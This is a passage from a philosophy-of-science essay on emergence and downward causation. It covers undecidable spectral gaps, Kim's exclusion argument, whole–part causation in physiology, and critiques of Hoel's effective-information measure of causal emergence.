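In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) studied an infinite grid of spins made of one repeated block. They chose the couplings between spins so that, when the grid has the least possible energy, each row of blocks performs one step of a calculation on the result of the row before. A magnetic field along the first row sets the input. Successive rows record the steps of a computer program, which can run forever because the grid is infinite.

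Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. This is called the halting problem. Gu and colleagues added large blocks whose spins all point up or all point down, depending on whether a digit in the calculation is 1 or 0. The grid's average magnetisation then depends on what the program does in the long run, so no single method can calculate the magnetisation of every such grid from its couplings. The same is true of several other properties, including how far correlations between spins extend.

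Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved a similar result in quantum physics. The spectral gap is the energy difference between a system's lowest-energy state and the next one up. They considered square grids in which every site has the same finite number of states and interacts only with its neighbours. As such a grid grows without limit, the gap may stay above some fixed positive amount, or the possible energies may form a continuous range starting at the lowest.

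For every whole number n, Cubitt and colleagues describe a set of interactions between neighbours on a grid. If a certain program stops when given n as its input, the grid has a gap of at least 1, in units where no interaction is stronger than 1. If the program never stops, the grid has no gap. A general method for telling whether a grid has a gap would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

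Their proof uses a tile pattern that never repeats and contains squares of larger and larger sizes. In effect, each square runs the program, with as much memory as fits along its side. If the program takes a very long time to stop, its stopping affects the energy only in squares large enough for it to finish. Smaller grids seem to have no gap, and then one suddenly appears at some larger size. No general method can calculate that size, so physicists who simulate larger and larger grids can't always tell whether a trend will continue.

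Both results depend on the system being infinite. A computer could in principle find every energy of a finite grid and read off the gap, but this quickly becomes impossible in practice as the grid grows. Even a 20-by-20 grid with two states per site has about 10¹²⁰ combined states. *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (2012) connects the undecidable properties found by Gu and colleagues to NP-complete problems about finite grids. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems. Finite grids can therefore still be very hard to predict, but only because the calculation may take too long.

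The main results also concern infinite families of systems. For any one system, either a program that prints "gap" or a program that prints "no gap" gives the right answer, even if we don't know which. Cubitt and colleagues do prove that, whatever consistent axioms mathematicians adopt, there are particular grids for which the axioms can neither prove nor disprove that there is a gap. The interactions still determine whether there is one, just as the rules of the Game of Life determine the future of every pattern.

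Gu and colleagues conclude that a "theory of everything" might not explain all large-scale behaviour. They defend using infinite grids by arguing that physicists already need infinite systems to understand real phase transitions, such as boiling. This defence is weak because an infinite grid is useful for studying boiling when large finite amounts of water behave almost exactly like it. By contrast, the undecidable properties depend on what a program does after an unlimited number of steps, and no real magnet is big enough to hold those steps. The proofs therefore set a limit on general methods of derivation but give no evidence of new laws at larger scales.

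Later work has made the limit harder to dismiss as a mathematical oddity. Cubitt and colleagues admitted that their models were highly artificial, and they didn't know whether the result held for rows of particles. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) showed that it does. *Chaitin Phase Transition* (2024) describes a system with just one phase transition, as many real materials have, but no program can calculate exactly where it occurs.

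Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026), in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, removed any dependence on what happens at a system's edges. They found a general method for calculating upper limits on the gap that get as close as we like to the true value, and proved that no general method can do the same with lower limits. Progress on particular materials is still possible despite this general undecidability. For example, they used their method to prove that the gap in a much-studied magnet, whose spins form a pattern of triangles and hexagons, is at most 0.94 times the strength of its coupling.

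### Batterman and Butterfield

The theory of phase transitions relies on infinite systems, which has led to a debate about reduction. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) explains that the equations for a finite Ising magnet add up a finite number of smooth terms, so only an infinite magnet can have a sharp jump. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Quantum Systems* (Landsman, 2013) describes a similar puzzle about broken symmetry, which in theory no finite system should have, even though many real, finite materials do.

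Batterman argues that explanations of this kind resist reduction. In *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops* (2004), he holds that at critical points we can't reduce the large-scale theory of heat to the theory of particles, because the step to infinitely many particles isn't smooth there.

Batterman's later work relies more on universality. The raindrops in one shower might explain one rainbow, but not why rainbows look alike in showers with drops of different sizes. Similarly, if we derived β separately for water and for xenon, we would still not know why the two values agree. Batterman thinks we also need to explain why changing the molecules makes no difference.

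In *Less is Different*, Butterfield (2011) argues that emergence and reduction are compatible. He calls behaviour emergent if it is new and robust compared with that of the parts or of smaller systems, and he defines reduction as deduction using suitable definitions. A sharp jump is new because no finite magnet has one, but we can deduce it by letting the number of spins grow to infinity. He adds that finite magnets already have a weaker version, a very steep change, and that only this version is physically real.

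To see how steep the change can be, suppose N spins are locked together, so they all point up or all point down. On a scale from −1 (always down) to +1 (always up), their average direction in a magnetic field is tanh(Nh), where h is the field's effect on one spin divided by the temperature. Moving the average from −0.76 to +0.76 takes a change in h from −1 to +1 for a single spin, but only from −10⁻²⁰ to +10⁻²⁰ for 10²⁰ spins. The curve is smooth, but no instrument could distinguish it from a jump. Butterfield therefore endorses Paul Mainwood's proposal that a finite kettle of water boils if an infinite amount of water would have a sharp transition and the kettle holds enough molecules.

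According to *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021), Batterman accepts that the explanation doesn't require real infinite systems but thinks it requires the mathematics of infinity, particularly to find fixed points, which are descriptions that stay the same when we zoom out. The paper disputes this by sketching how to find them without infinitely many steps. For the row of spins, for example, we can solve K = ½ ln cosh 2K instead of removing spins forever. The only finite solution is K = 0, which means complete disorder.

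Butterfield has the better argument about infinity. Batterman is right that separate derivations for water and xenon would leave their agreement unexplained. But renormalisation explains the agreement by starting from how the parts interact and working out which features still matter at larger scales. It still explains wholes by their parts and relations, though it covers many materials at once.

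Rizi treats emergence as something scientists can measure and, much like Carroll and Parola, looks for large-scale descriptions that still make good predictions. One of his examples is measles. In a population without immunity, each case infects about 15 other people. If people mix at random and a fraction v of them are immune, each case infects about 15 × (1 − v) people. Outbreaks die out when this number is below 1, so about 93% of people need to be immune.

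That calculation ignores everything about individuals except whether they are immune. But Rizi points out that people mix mostly within families, neighbourhoods and institutions, so it also matters who is immune. Even if 93% of a country is immune, measles can spread through a school where most children are not. A large-scale description can therefore leave out something important in one population but not in another, so we have to check.

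Rizi also says that appealing to strong emergence goes beyond the scientific method. That claim is too strict, because scientists could test brains for the kind of new effect that Carroll and Parola describe.

In physics, larger scales are independent of many of the details below them. A fluid's molecules determine everything it does, but β would be the same if they had a different shape or attracted each other more strongly. The degree of independence depends on the question, since the same changes would alter the temperature at which the liquid and the vapour become one fluid.

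## Can a whole act on its own parts?

In many species of termite, the soldiers have jaws so specialised for fighting that workers have to feed them. Chemistry can explain how a soldier's cells make the proteins in its jaws, but not why termites have genes for such jaws. To explain that, we need to know that colonies with well-armed soldiers survived attacks and left more descendants than other colonies. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued from cases like this, in *‘Downward Causation’ in Hierarchically Organised Biological Systems* (1974), that facts about whole animals and colonies partly determine which molecules later termites contain. He called this "downward causation".

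"Downward" here means from past colonies to the genes of their descendants, not from a soldier's jaws to the proteins inside them. Campbell called this a "back-handed" kind of causation, because natural selection only filters what ordinary physical causes have already produced. According to Counterbalance's *Downward Causation*, he thought bottom-up accounts were necessary in biology but incomplete.

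The philosopher Elliott Sober has questioned how much this editing can explain. Suppose a school lets only children who read at third-grade level into a room. The rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not how any of them learned to read. Likewise, selection may explain why most soldiers have strong jaws without explaining why a particular soldier does.

Martínez and Moya (2011), in *Natural Selection and Multi-Level Causation*, reply that selection also affects which new variations are likely to arise. They draw on Karen Neander's point that each round of selection starts from the results of the last. Throwing eight dice until they all show six at once takes about 1.7 million throws on average, but only about 15 if we keep each six and throw the remaining dice again. Selection has no target, but it keeps useful changes, which makes combinations of them far more likely.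 The success of whole animals therefore helps explain the form of later ones. This is a good case for downward causation over generations, but it doesn't involve a whole acting on its current parts.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Many emergentists wanted wholes to do more than this. Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, describes it as a basic tenet of emergentism that emergent properties can control the lower-level processes they emerge from. A woman's thirst, for example, would help to move the particles in her arm as she reaches for a glass. Kim's best-known argument against this has four premises:

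1. Dependence: the woman's thirst supervenes on the state of her brain, so she couldn't be in that brain state without being thirsty.
2. Causal closure: the movement of her arm has a sufficient physical cause, which is presumably the same brain state.
3. No systematic double causation: an effect with one sufficient cause doesn't regularly have a second, separate cause at the same time.
4. Distinctness: her thirst is not the same thing as her brain state.

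It follows that her thirst doesn't move her arm.

An effect can have two sufficient causes, as when two members of a firing squad hit a prisoner at the same moment. Those shots are independent, but thirst never occurs without a brain state of some kind. If both thirst and the brain state moved the arm, every deliberate movement would have two sufficient causes, which Kim found too much to believe.

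The argument also applies to causes that seem to stay on one level. For example, thirst might make the woman irritable. Her irritability depends on her brain too, and Kim reasoned that her thirst could make her irritable only by helping to produce the brain state that irritability depends on. So anyone who believes that mental states cause other mental states also has to believe in downward causation.

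Believers in strong emergence can reject causal closure. Most other replies reject distinctness or the premise about double causation.

If the woman's thirst is her brain state, there is only one cause. Multiple realisation makes this harder to accept, since a thirsty dog has a different brain. Kim's solution is to define a property by what it does. He defines a gene, for example, as whatever passes on traits from parents to offspring. Biologists found that DNA does this and worked out how. Thirst could similarly be whatever state makes an animal seek water, and that state could differ between dogs and people. Kim thought this method could work for abilities such as reasoning, but probably not for how experiences feel.

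Macdonald and Macdonald (2010), in *Emergence and Downward Causation*, treat thirst and the brain state as different properties but hold that one event can be an instance of both. The woman's being thirsty at noon is then the same event as her brain's being in that state, so the two don't compete as causes. But some properties of a cause have nothing to do with its effect. If a singer's last note shatters a glass, the glass breaks because the note is loud and has the right pitch, not because it is the last, so this reply also needs an account of which properties matter.

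Karen Bennett and Barry Loewer, among others, think double causation is harmless when the two causes are as closely linked as thirst and its brain state. *Experiments on Causal Exclusion* found that people without training in philosophy were willing to count both a higher-level property and the state that realises it as causes. This is evidence that Kim's premise is not common sense, though common sense could be wrong.

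Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson argue that the two causes overlap. Each property has a set of powers, and thirst has only some of the brain state's powers. The brain state can also produce a certain pattern on a brain scanner, for example, which thirst in general can't. When the woman reaches for the glass, she uses a power that belongs to both sets, so her movement doesn't have two separate causes. This gives thirst a role in moving her arm, but no power that her brain state lacks, so it supports only weak emergence.

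### Causes that fit their effects

Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that pecks at all red things and nothing else. Someone shows it a crimson card, and it pecks. The card's crimson color was enough to make the pigeon peck, but it seems misleading to call that the cause, because the pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet card too. The card's redness fits the effect better. Similarly, the woman would probably have reached for the glass even if a few of her nerve cells had fired slightly differently, so her thirst may be a better-fitting cause than her exact brain state.

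List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn this idea into a definition. The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if

- G is present in all the most similar situations where F is present, and
- G is absent in all the most similar situations where F is absent.

One of their examples is a drug that cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 milligrams or more. A patient takes 150 milligrams and recovers. Taking at least 150 milligrams made the difference. Taking more than 50 did not, because 100 would not have worked, and neither did taking exactly 150, because 200 would also have worked.

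On this account, a higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one when the effect doesn't depend on exactly how the higher-level property is realised. More precisely, the higher-level property must make a difference to the effect, and the effect must still occur in at least some of the most similar situations where something else realises that property. List and Menzies think this condition is usually met in psychology and the other special sciences.

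The table shows how their definition applies to pigeons if the experimenter could easily have picked any card in the laboratory. The card actually shown is crimson.

| Cards in the laboratory | What the pigeon pecks at | Does "red" make a difference? | Does "crimson" make a difference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crimson, scarlet and green | Anything red | Yes | No |
| Crimson, scarlet and green | Only crimson | No | Yes |
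| Crimson and green | Anything red | Yes | Yes |

The first and last rows could describe the same pigeon on different days. The bird and the crimson card can stay the same, but "crimson" stops being a cause when someone puts scarlet cards in the drawer. That result is reasonable if we want to know what an experimenter could change to stop the pecking, but odd if we want to know what physically made the pigeon peck.

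Kim wanted to know the second of these. He thought causes produce their effects, which he took to be more than making a difference to them. List and Menzies object that nobody has explained what producing an effect is. It can't just mean being sufficient for the effect, because a man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for his not getting pregnant but plays no part in it. This is a fair objection to one definition of production, but Kim could instead define it as the transfer of something physical, such as energy.

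Another objection is that if the woman's exact brain state isn't a cause of her movement, the movement may lack the sufficient physical cause that closure requires. List and Menzies can reply that the brain state is still sufficient for the movement, which is all that physics requires, even though it isn't what made the difference.

James Woodward, who defines causes by what happens when someone intervenes to change them, applied similar reasoning to an experiment on monkeys. Richard Andersen's team at Caltech recorded individual nerve cells in a part of the brain that encodes plans to reach. Their program predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for with 67.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It used average firing rates, and many sequences of firing give the same average. The monkey would have reached for the same target if its cells had fired in a different order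 at the same rate, so the reach depended on its intention rather than on the exact sequence.

This is good evidence that fine detail can be irrelevant, but weaker evidence that minds have effects that brains don't. The average firing rate, which is a property of nerve cells, fits the monkey's movement about as well as the intention does.

### Would Kim's argument remove every large cause?

Kim's premises don't rely on anything special about minds. A brain state depends on molecules, which depend on atoms, which depend on smaller particles. If thirst can't move an arm because the brain state is sufficient to move it, then it seems the brain state can't move it either, because the particles are sufficient. Ned Block added that if there are no smallest things, causes at each level would be replaced by causes at the level below, without end, and nothing would ever cause anything.

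Kim answered that the argument compares two properties of the same thing. The woman's thirst and her brain state are both properties of her, while the charge of an electron in her brain is not. Large things can also have powers that none of their parts have. A ten-kilogram table moves the pointer on a scale to ten, which none of its legs could do alone.

The table's mass still depends on its particles, so Kim also relied on identity, holding that being water or having a certain mass just is having parts of certain kinds in a certain arrangement. If so, there is only one property and nothing for it to compete with. This also answers Block's worry about endless division, since describing a single property in ever finer detail doesn't take away its effects. Holubenko, who defends Kim, concludes that none of Block's objections resolves the contradiction Kim found in non-reductive physicalism.

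Kim's answer works well for mass. It is less convincing for properties that many different arrangements can realise, because "has this arrangement or that one or some other" is awkward to call a single property. Even where the answer works, it lets large things be causes by identifying them with arrangements of small parts, so it doesn't support the idea that a whole adds something of its own to what those parts do.

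### A tennis player and his cells

Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, discuss a man called Hal whose muscle cells begin to use more glucose soon after he starts a tennis match. It is natural to say they do so because Hal is playing tennis, which sounds like a whole acting on its parts.

Craver and Bechtel break the case into steps. Nerve signals make Hal's muscles contract. Contraction turns ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, into ADP. The extra ADP allows the last steps in the breakdown of glucose to go faster, which lets the earlier steps go ahead too. Each step is an ordinary effect of one part of Hal on another.

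Those nerve signals and contractions are also part of Hal's playing tennis. Craver and Bechtel call this relation constitution and argue that it isn't causation. A man who pushes a cart full of hot dogs to a street corner also moves the hot dogs, but he shouldn't charge separately for moving the cart and moving its contents. Similarly, once Hal's muscles, nerves and limbs are doing what they do in tennis, nothing more has to happen for Hal to be playing.

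Craver and Bechtel argue that a whole doesn't cause changes in its own parts, partly because causes usually work in one direction. A virus causes spots, but painting spots on someone doesn't cause an infection. The link between a whole and its working parts, however, goes both ways. When scientists give someone a memory task, the hippocampus becomes active, and when the hippocampus is damaged, the person's memory gets worse. Craver and Bechtel think this is because a change in the whole is already a change in at least some of its parts.

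Kim found a problem with causation between a whole and its parts at a single moment. Suppose a cell has a certain property because of what the whole body is doing, and the body is doing it because the cell has that property. If each causes the other with no delay, each has to be in place before the other can produce it.

Things of different sizes can still affect each other. An army can trample a plant, and a virus can kill a general. The plant isn't part of the army, and the virus isn't part of the general's normal working body, so these are cases of causation and can't be confused with parts making up a whole.

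Craver and Bechtel's account leaves open which parts belong together as a mechanism. In *Explicating Top-Down Causation Using Networks and Dynamics*, Bechtel (2017) suggests looking for groups of parts with many connections to each other and few to anything else. The behaviour of such a group can limit how any one member responds to a signal from outside. The whole then has a larger role than a cart does in moving the hot dogs inside it, but the limits still come from other members of the group.

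### A voltage and its channels

The physiologist Denis Noble describes a case that is harder to explain for anyone who thinks wholes never act on their parts. Every living cell has a voltage across its outer membrane, called the membrane potential. This voltage changes when electrically charged atoms, or ions, pass through protein channels in the membrane. Many of these channels have charged sections that the voltage pushes on, so a change in voltage can open or close the channels.

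The inside of a heart pacemaker cell starts at about −60 millivolts relative to the outside and slowly becomes less negative. At around −40 millivolts, many calcium channels open. Calcium ions flow in, which raises the voltage and opens more calcium channels. Once the voltage is above zero, these channels close and potassium channels open. Potassium ions flow out, the voltage falls, and the cycle starts again.

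In simplified form, two rules describe the loop:

rate of change of voltage = −(total outward current through the channels) / C

rate at which channels open and close = a function of the voltage

C is the membrane's capacitance, which measures how much charge it takes to change the voltage. No single channel has a rhythm of its own. Noble showed this with a computer model of a heart cell. He let the cell beat normally for a few cycles, then held the voltage constant in the equations for the channels. The channels stopped opening and closing in rhythm and settled into steady states.

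This is the kind of intervention that Woodward's account requires, and the voltage also passes List and Menzies's test. Changing the potential by 100 millivolts takes about 6,000 ions per square micrometre of membrane. A different 6,000 ions, or the same ones in slightly different places, would open the same channels, so the voltage makes a difference to the channels but the exact arrangement of the ions doesn't.

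But the voltage adds no force beyond those of the charged particles in and around the cell. In principle, we could add up the push of every ion on the charged section of a channel, and the voltage summarises that total. Noble concludes that no level has a privileged role in causing what organisms do. His example supports that conclusion if it means that a biologist has to include the voltage to understand a heartbeat, but it doesn't show that the laws for particles are incomplete.

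Noble's case is compatible with Craver and Bechtel's account of Hal. The voltage consists of separated charges, not channels, so it is different enough from a channel for one to affect the other in the ordinary way. But the whole cell's beating consists partly of its channels opening and closing, so it would be a mistake to say that the beating makes them open and close.

### At the same moment or later

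The effects in Noble's loop also take time. The voltage at one moment affects how many channels are open a fraction of a millisecond later, and those channels then affect the subsequent voltage. The voltage and the channels don't have to determine each other at the same moment, so Kim's circle doesn't arise.

Let *a* be the complete state of a cell's particles now, and let *V* be the cell's voltage now. *V* is a coarse-graining of *a*, so *a* fixes *V*. For *V* to change *a* at the same moment, the particles would have to be in one state to give the cell that voltage and in a different state because of it, which is impossible. *V* can still make a difference to the particles' state a moment later. But if the laws for particles are complete, *a* is sufficient for that later state, so *V* adds no information about it. A whole would be strongly emergent if it contributed something to the later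 state of its parts beyond what their current state contributes.

A rolling wheel is a common example of downward causation at a single moment. When a wheel rolls at 10 kilometres an hour, a particle at the top of its rim is moving at 20 and one touching the road is momentarily still, seemingly because the wheel is rolling. *Mental Causation and Metaphysical Gloss* quotes John Heil's answer, that this is "downward causal explanation, but not downward causation". The wheel's rolling at that moment consists of its particles' motions, so mentioning it is a quick way to describe them all together. But the wheel's shape a second ago helps to explain where each particle is now, because the particles have held each other in place since then.

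### Constraints and boundary conditions

Some defenders of downward causation say that wholes constrain their parts rather than push them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard Pattee thought that higher levels of control limit the degrees of freedom of lower ones, meaning the number of independent ways they can change. For example, a bead can move in three dimensions in empty space, but only along the wire if it is threaded on one.

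The wire isn't part of the bead, so this is one thing constraining another. In an example from Principia Cybernetica Web's *Downward Causation*, the constraint seems to come from the whole. The laws of physics require snow crystals to have sixfold symmetry but allow countless shapes. Once a crystal begins to form, its shape limits where molecules can be. The molecules already in the crystal impose this limit by attracting new ones more strongly at some places than at others, so an earlier arrangement of parts affects a later one.

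The biologist Terrence Deacon warns that we can miss such constraints when we take a system apart. This is good advice for anyone who studies parts one at a time, but it doesn't count against reduction, because such a constraint is a relation between parts.

The cosmologist George Ellis has built a much broader theory on examples like these. In *Top-down causation and emergence*, he proposes a test in which we change a higher-level condition and see whether anything changes at a lower level. For example, if we slowly compress some air to half its volume without letting heat escape, its molecules move about 15% faster on average.

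The test works, but we can also follow each molecule. One that hits a stationary piston head-on at 500 metres a second bounces back at the same speed. If the piston is moving inwards at 1 metre a second, the molecule bounces back at 502. So the molecules get their extra speed from the piston, which is outside the gas, and not from the gas itself.

Physicists call facts like the piston's position boundary conditions. The laws of motion don't fix them, and Ellis is right that we can't predict what a system will do from those laws alone. The same computer can play music or edit photographs, depending on which program someone has loaded. But boundary conditions are physical too. If our description of the system includes the atoms of the piston, or the charges that store the program, the condition is no longer something extra that acts from above.

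Ellis (2005) makes a more ambitious argument in *Physics and the Real World*, concluding that minds probably have causal powers of their own because he finds it absurd that random fluctuations in the early universe could have made the *Mona Lisa* inevitable. But physical causes could be sufficient at every step, or at least fix the chances of what happens next, without making a painting inevitable 14 billion years ahead. Those causes would include Leonardo's brain, a physical thing shaped by a long history of evolution and learning.

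Ellis (2023), in *Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology*, holds that downward causation happens both at a single moment and over time, and that causal closure is true only of all levels taken together. His best examples are of causation over time. Polar bears have genes for white fur because of where their ancestors lived, and a thermostat turns on the heating after the room gets cold. These examples fit List and Menzies's account of causes well, and they don't require him to reject closure at the level of physics.

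Barandiaran (2026), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, looks for the beginnings of agency in protocells, simple precursors of living cells. A protocell must keep interacting with its surroundings to stay alive. Its membrane can hold in the chemicals that will later make more membrane, so its organisation now affects which molecules it will contain in an hour, which is again an effect over time. Barandiaran denies that all properties follow from lower levels, but the protocell only weakly supports this view, because ordinary chemistry seems enough to explain each reaction that keeps it going.

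The physicist Sean Carroll argues in *Downward Causation* that a whole cannot act on its own parts, because the equations for atoms already have a unique solution and a higher level can add nothing to it. Similarly, the equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 2 are enough to determine that x is 6 and y is 4. Any further equation either agrees with this and adds nothing, or contradicts it and leaves no solution.

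This is a strong argument against the claim that a whole adds an influence to laws that are already complete, whether at the same moment or later. It doesn't count against the claim that a voltage makes a difference in List and Menzies's sense, since a true statement about the voltage would agree with the equations for the particles. Carroll accepts that feelings and choices are real and can be causes, as long as we use one vocabulary at a time. He thinks asking what effect his feelings have on his protons is a kind of grammatical mistake.

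Noble's model combines the voltage of a whole cell with the states of its protein channels, which seems to break Carroll's rule. But Carroll also said, in reply to a reader, that when a description can't by itself predict what will happen, we should add to it until it can. Noble's equations for the heart do this, and they work because they include both the voltage and the channels.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agrees with Carroll about the physics but is more willing to speak of higher-level causes. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, which mainly criticises a mathematical measure of causation at different scales, he gives the example of scratching his nose because it itched. He also thinks that the particles in his nose, and the laws that govern them, fully determine what it does, or at least the probability of each outcome. Leaving aside the puzzle of why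 an itch feels like anything, he sees no conflict between these claims, only many steps between particles and noses for scientists to work out. The itch comes before the scratch, so this is another effect over time, which a reductionist can accept.

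## Measuring which scale does the causal work

A good explanation of a heartbeat can include both a voltage and the ions behind it, which leaves open whether one of them has more causal influence. Since 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues have tried to answer such questions quantitatively. They score a detailed description of a system and a coarse-grained one by how reliably causes lead to distinct effects in each, and they call it causal emergence when the coarse-grained description scores higher. Aaronson wrote his post on higher-level causation mainly to dispute this idea.

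### Effective information

*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) uses a measure called effective information. To calculate it, we set a system to each of its possible states equally often and see which state comes next. Effective information is how much we learn, on average, about the state we set from seeing the next one. It is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

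We have to set the states ourselves because two things can predict each other even when neither affects the other. Hoel's *A primer on causal emergence* gives the example of swimwear sales in June, which could predict air conditioner sales in July.

Suppose a cat lives in a house with a kitchen, a hall and a study, and there is a closed shed in the garden. If the cat is in the house, an hour later it is equally likely to be in any of the three rooms. If it is in the shed, it stays there. We put the cat in each of the four places equally often.

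An hour later, the cat is equally likely to be in each of the four places, so our uncertainty about where it will be is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If we know that it started in one of the rooms, three places are still possible, and our uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. If we know that it started in the shed, we have no uncertainty. The cat starts in a room three times out of four, so

effective information = 2 − (¾ × 1.585 + ¼ × 0) = 0.81 bits.

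This is how much you can learn about the later place from the starting place, and the amount is always the same in the other direction.

Now suppose we record only whether the cat is in the house or the shed. Each state always leads to itself. If we set the two states equally often, we can tell from the next state exactly which one we chose, so effective information is 1 bit. The coarse description has half as many states as the detailed one but higher effective information.

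Hoel explains this by splitting the score into two factors, size and effectiveness. Size depends on the number of states. A light switch with two positions can score at most 1 bit, while a dial with 256 settings can score up to 8. Effectiveness runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close each state comes to having one definite effect that no other state has. The detailed description of the cat has a size of 2 bits and an effectiveness of 0.41, while the coarse one has a size of 1 bit and an effectiveness of 1.

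Effectiveness also falls when many states lead to the same next state. Hoel describes a network of six logic gates where this happens without any randomness. The detailed description scores 2.43 bits, and the best coarse description scores 3 bits.

### Changing the experiment

The coarse description of the cat wins only because we changed the experiment. When we tested the detailed description, we put the cat in the shed a quarter of the time. When we tested the coarse one, we put it there half the time. If we keep the original frequencies of ¾ for the house and ¼ for the shed, the coarse description scores

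−(¾ log₂ ¾ + ¼ log₂ ¼) = 0.81 bits,

the same as the detailed one. We could also use the new frequencies for both, putting the cat in the shed half the time and in each room a sixth of the time. Then both descriptions score 1 bit.

Hoel generalises the example to any number of states. In the cat's case, this means adding rooms to the house:

| Places | Detailed description, places equally often | House or shed, equally often | House or shed, original frequencies |
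| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 rooms and the shed | 0.81 bits | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |
| 7 rooms and the shed | 0.54 bits | 1 bit | 0.54 bits |
| 99 rooms and the shed | 0.08 bits | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| 999 rooms and the shed | 0.01 bits | 1 bit | 0.01 bits |

The last column shows that the coarse description's apparent advantage, which grows with the size of the house, comes entirely from putting the cat in the shed more often.

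The same thing happens in every system. In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) point out that a coarse-graining can never carry more information about the future than the detailed states, as long as the frequencies match. They also object that setting every state equally often gives weight to changes that a system may never make. The shed still contributes to the score even if nobody ever puts the cat there.

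Hoel compares a coarse description to a code that lets people send messages reliably over a noisy telephone line. The comparison is good, but it supports the critics, because a code doesn't increase the maximum information a line can carry. Likewise, the detailed probabilities of the cat's movements already allow 1 bit, and the coarse description helps us find the settings that achieve it.

*Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026) defends weighting settings equally at every scale. When we test whether a light switch works, we compare "up" with "down" and don't weight them by how many atoms are involved. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) compares this to running a randomised trial at each scale. This is a sensible way to test a switch, but less sensible for comparing two descriptions of the same switch, because a difference between their scores may then come from the tests.

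Dewhurst (2021) raises a related philosophical objection in *Causal emergence from effective information*, arguing that Hoel's approach supports only epistemic emergence, which concerns what we can know about a system. The cat example supports this, since knowing that only "house or shed" matters is useful but doesn't change how the cat moves.

In *Causal Emergence* (2022), Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee argue that Hoel's large-scale interventions can be ambiguous. Suppose the kitchen had a cat flap leading to the shed. Putting the cat "in the house" would then have different results depending on which room the cat was put in, and Hoel's method would average over the rooms. They also show that leaving out a variable and then grouping states can give a different causal description from doing so in the reverse order.

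Hoel's 2026 paper deals with part of the ambiguity by discarding groupings that misrepresent how the detailed system behaves. But Jansma and Hoel dropped this check because it made no significant difference to their results, so some of the groupings they count may still be ambiguous.

Hoel has also tried to show that causal emergence doesn't depend on one measure. Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, examined more than a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, statistics, psychology and other fields. An earlier version, *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), reports that all of them showed causal emergence in a simple model with enough uncertainty, and that the result changed little with the choice of settings. This is a better reply than the light switch, but Comolatti and Hoel also find that the measures all combine the same few ingredients,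 so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent measures would be.

### Sharing the work among scales

In the blog post *Now published*, Hoel admits that the original theory had "holes and flaws". One was that it picked a single scale and ignored the others. Another was that effective information rewards descriptions for having more states. Suppose eight states form two groups of four, and each state leads at random to any state in its own group. The eight-state description and the two-group description both score 1 bit, so the original theory finds no causal emergence, although the groups capture everything predictable about the system.

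The revised theory removes the reward for size. In its main version, the score is

(information that the state we set gives about the next state) / log₂ (number of states).

This is the effectiveness from the original theory. In the eight-state example, the detailed description scores 1/3 and the two-group description scores 1.

Jansma and Hoel calculate this score for every way of grouping a system's states. There are 15 ways to group four states and 4,140 ways to group eight. A grouping contributes to the system's causal workings if it scores higher than every finer description of the same states. Its contribution is its score minus the highest score among those finer descriptions. The table shows some results for the cat, with every state in each description set equally often.

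| Description | Score | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four separate places | 0.41 | 0.41 (the starting score) |
| Kitchen and hall grouped | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| All three rooms grouped | 1 | 0.42 |
| Study and shed grouped | 0.05 | None |

Grouping either of the other two pairs of rooms also contributes 0.17, so five of the 15 descriptions contribute something. Grouping the study with the shed is harmful because the two have very different futures.

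Jansma and Hoel call a system top-heavy if most of the contributions come from descriptions with few states, and bottom-heavy if most come from descriptions nearly as detailed as the original. To see what produces each kind, they grew networks of 40 states, one state at a time. New states tended to connect to states that already had many connections, and Jansma and Hoel varied the strength of this tendency. A weak tendency produced bottom-heavy systems, while a strong one produced top-heavy systems in which large clusters of states had much the same future. The contributions were most varied and most widely spread when the chance of a new connection was about proportional to the number of existing ones.

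Jansma and Hoel also designed systems in which only one coarse description contributes. One way to do this is to use states that lead to each other in a cycle, since grouping only part of the cycle doesn't simplify anything. Some of their examples have seven states, and just one of the 877 possible descriptions adds anything beyond the starting score. These results show that their measurement method can distinguish between small artificial systems whose probabilities they already know, but they haven't yet applied it to large sets of real data.

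Hoel presents this sharing of causal work as an answer to Kim's exclusion argument, because a large-scale cause no longer has to compete with a small-scale one. He also argues that causal emergence no longer depends on setting every state equally often. This is true in the cat's case, where "house or shed" scores 0.81 with the original frequencies, still about twice the detailed description's 0.41.

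But both descriptions carry 0.81 bits of information, and the score doubles only because we divide by 1 bit instead of 2. Coarse-graining can't add information when the frequencies stay the same, so every gain of this kind comes from tracking fewer states. Hoel also offers a version based on whether causes are sufficient and necessary for their effects, and there too the coarse state is easier to predict. For example, a cat in the house will always be in the house an hour later, but a cat in the kitchen will still be in the kitchen only a third of the time.

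The revised score therefore measures something close to emergence as Shalizi defines it, which is more efficient prediction. That is worth measuring, but it is a weaker claim than the original one, that a larger-scale description can be more informative than the full small-scale one.

### Information that only the parts together provide

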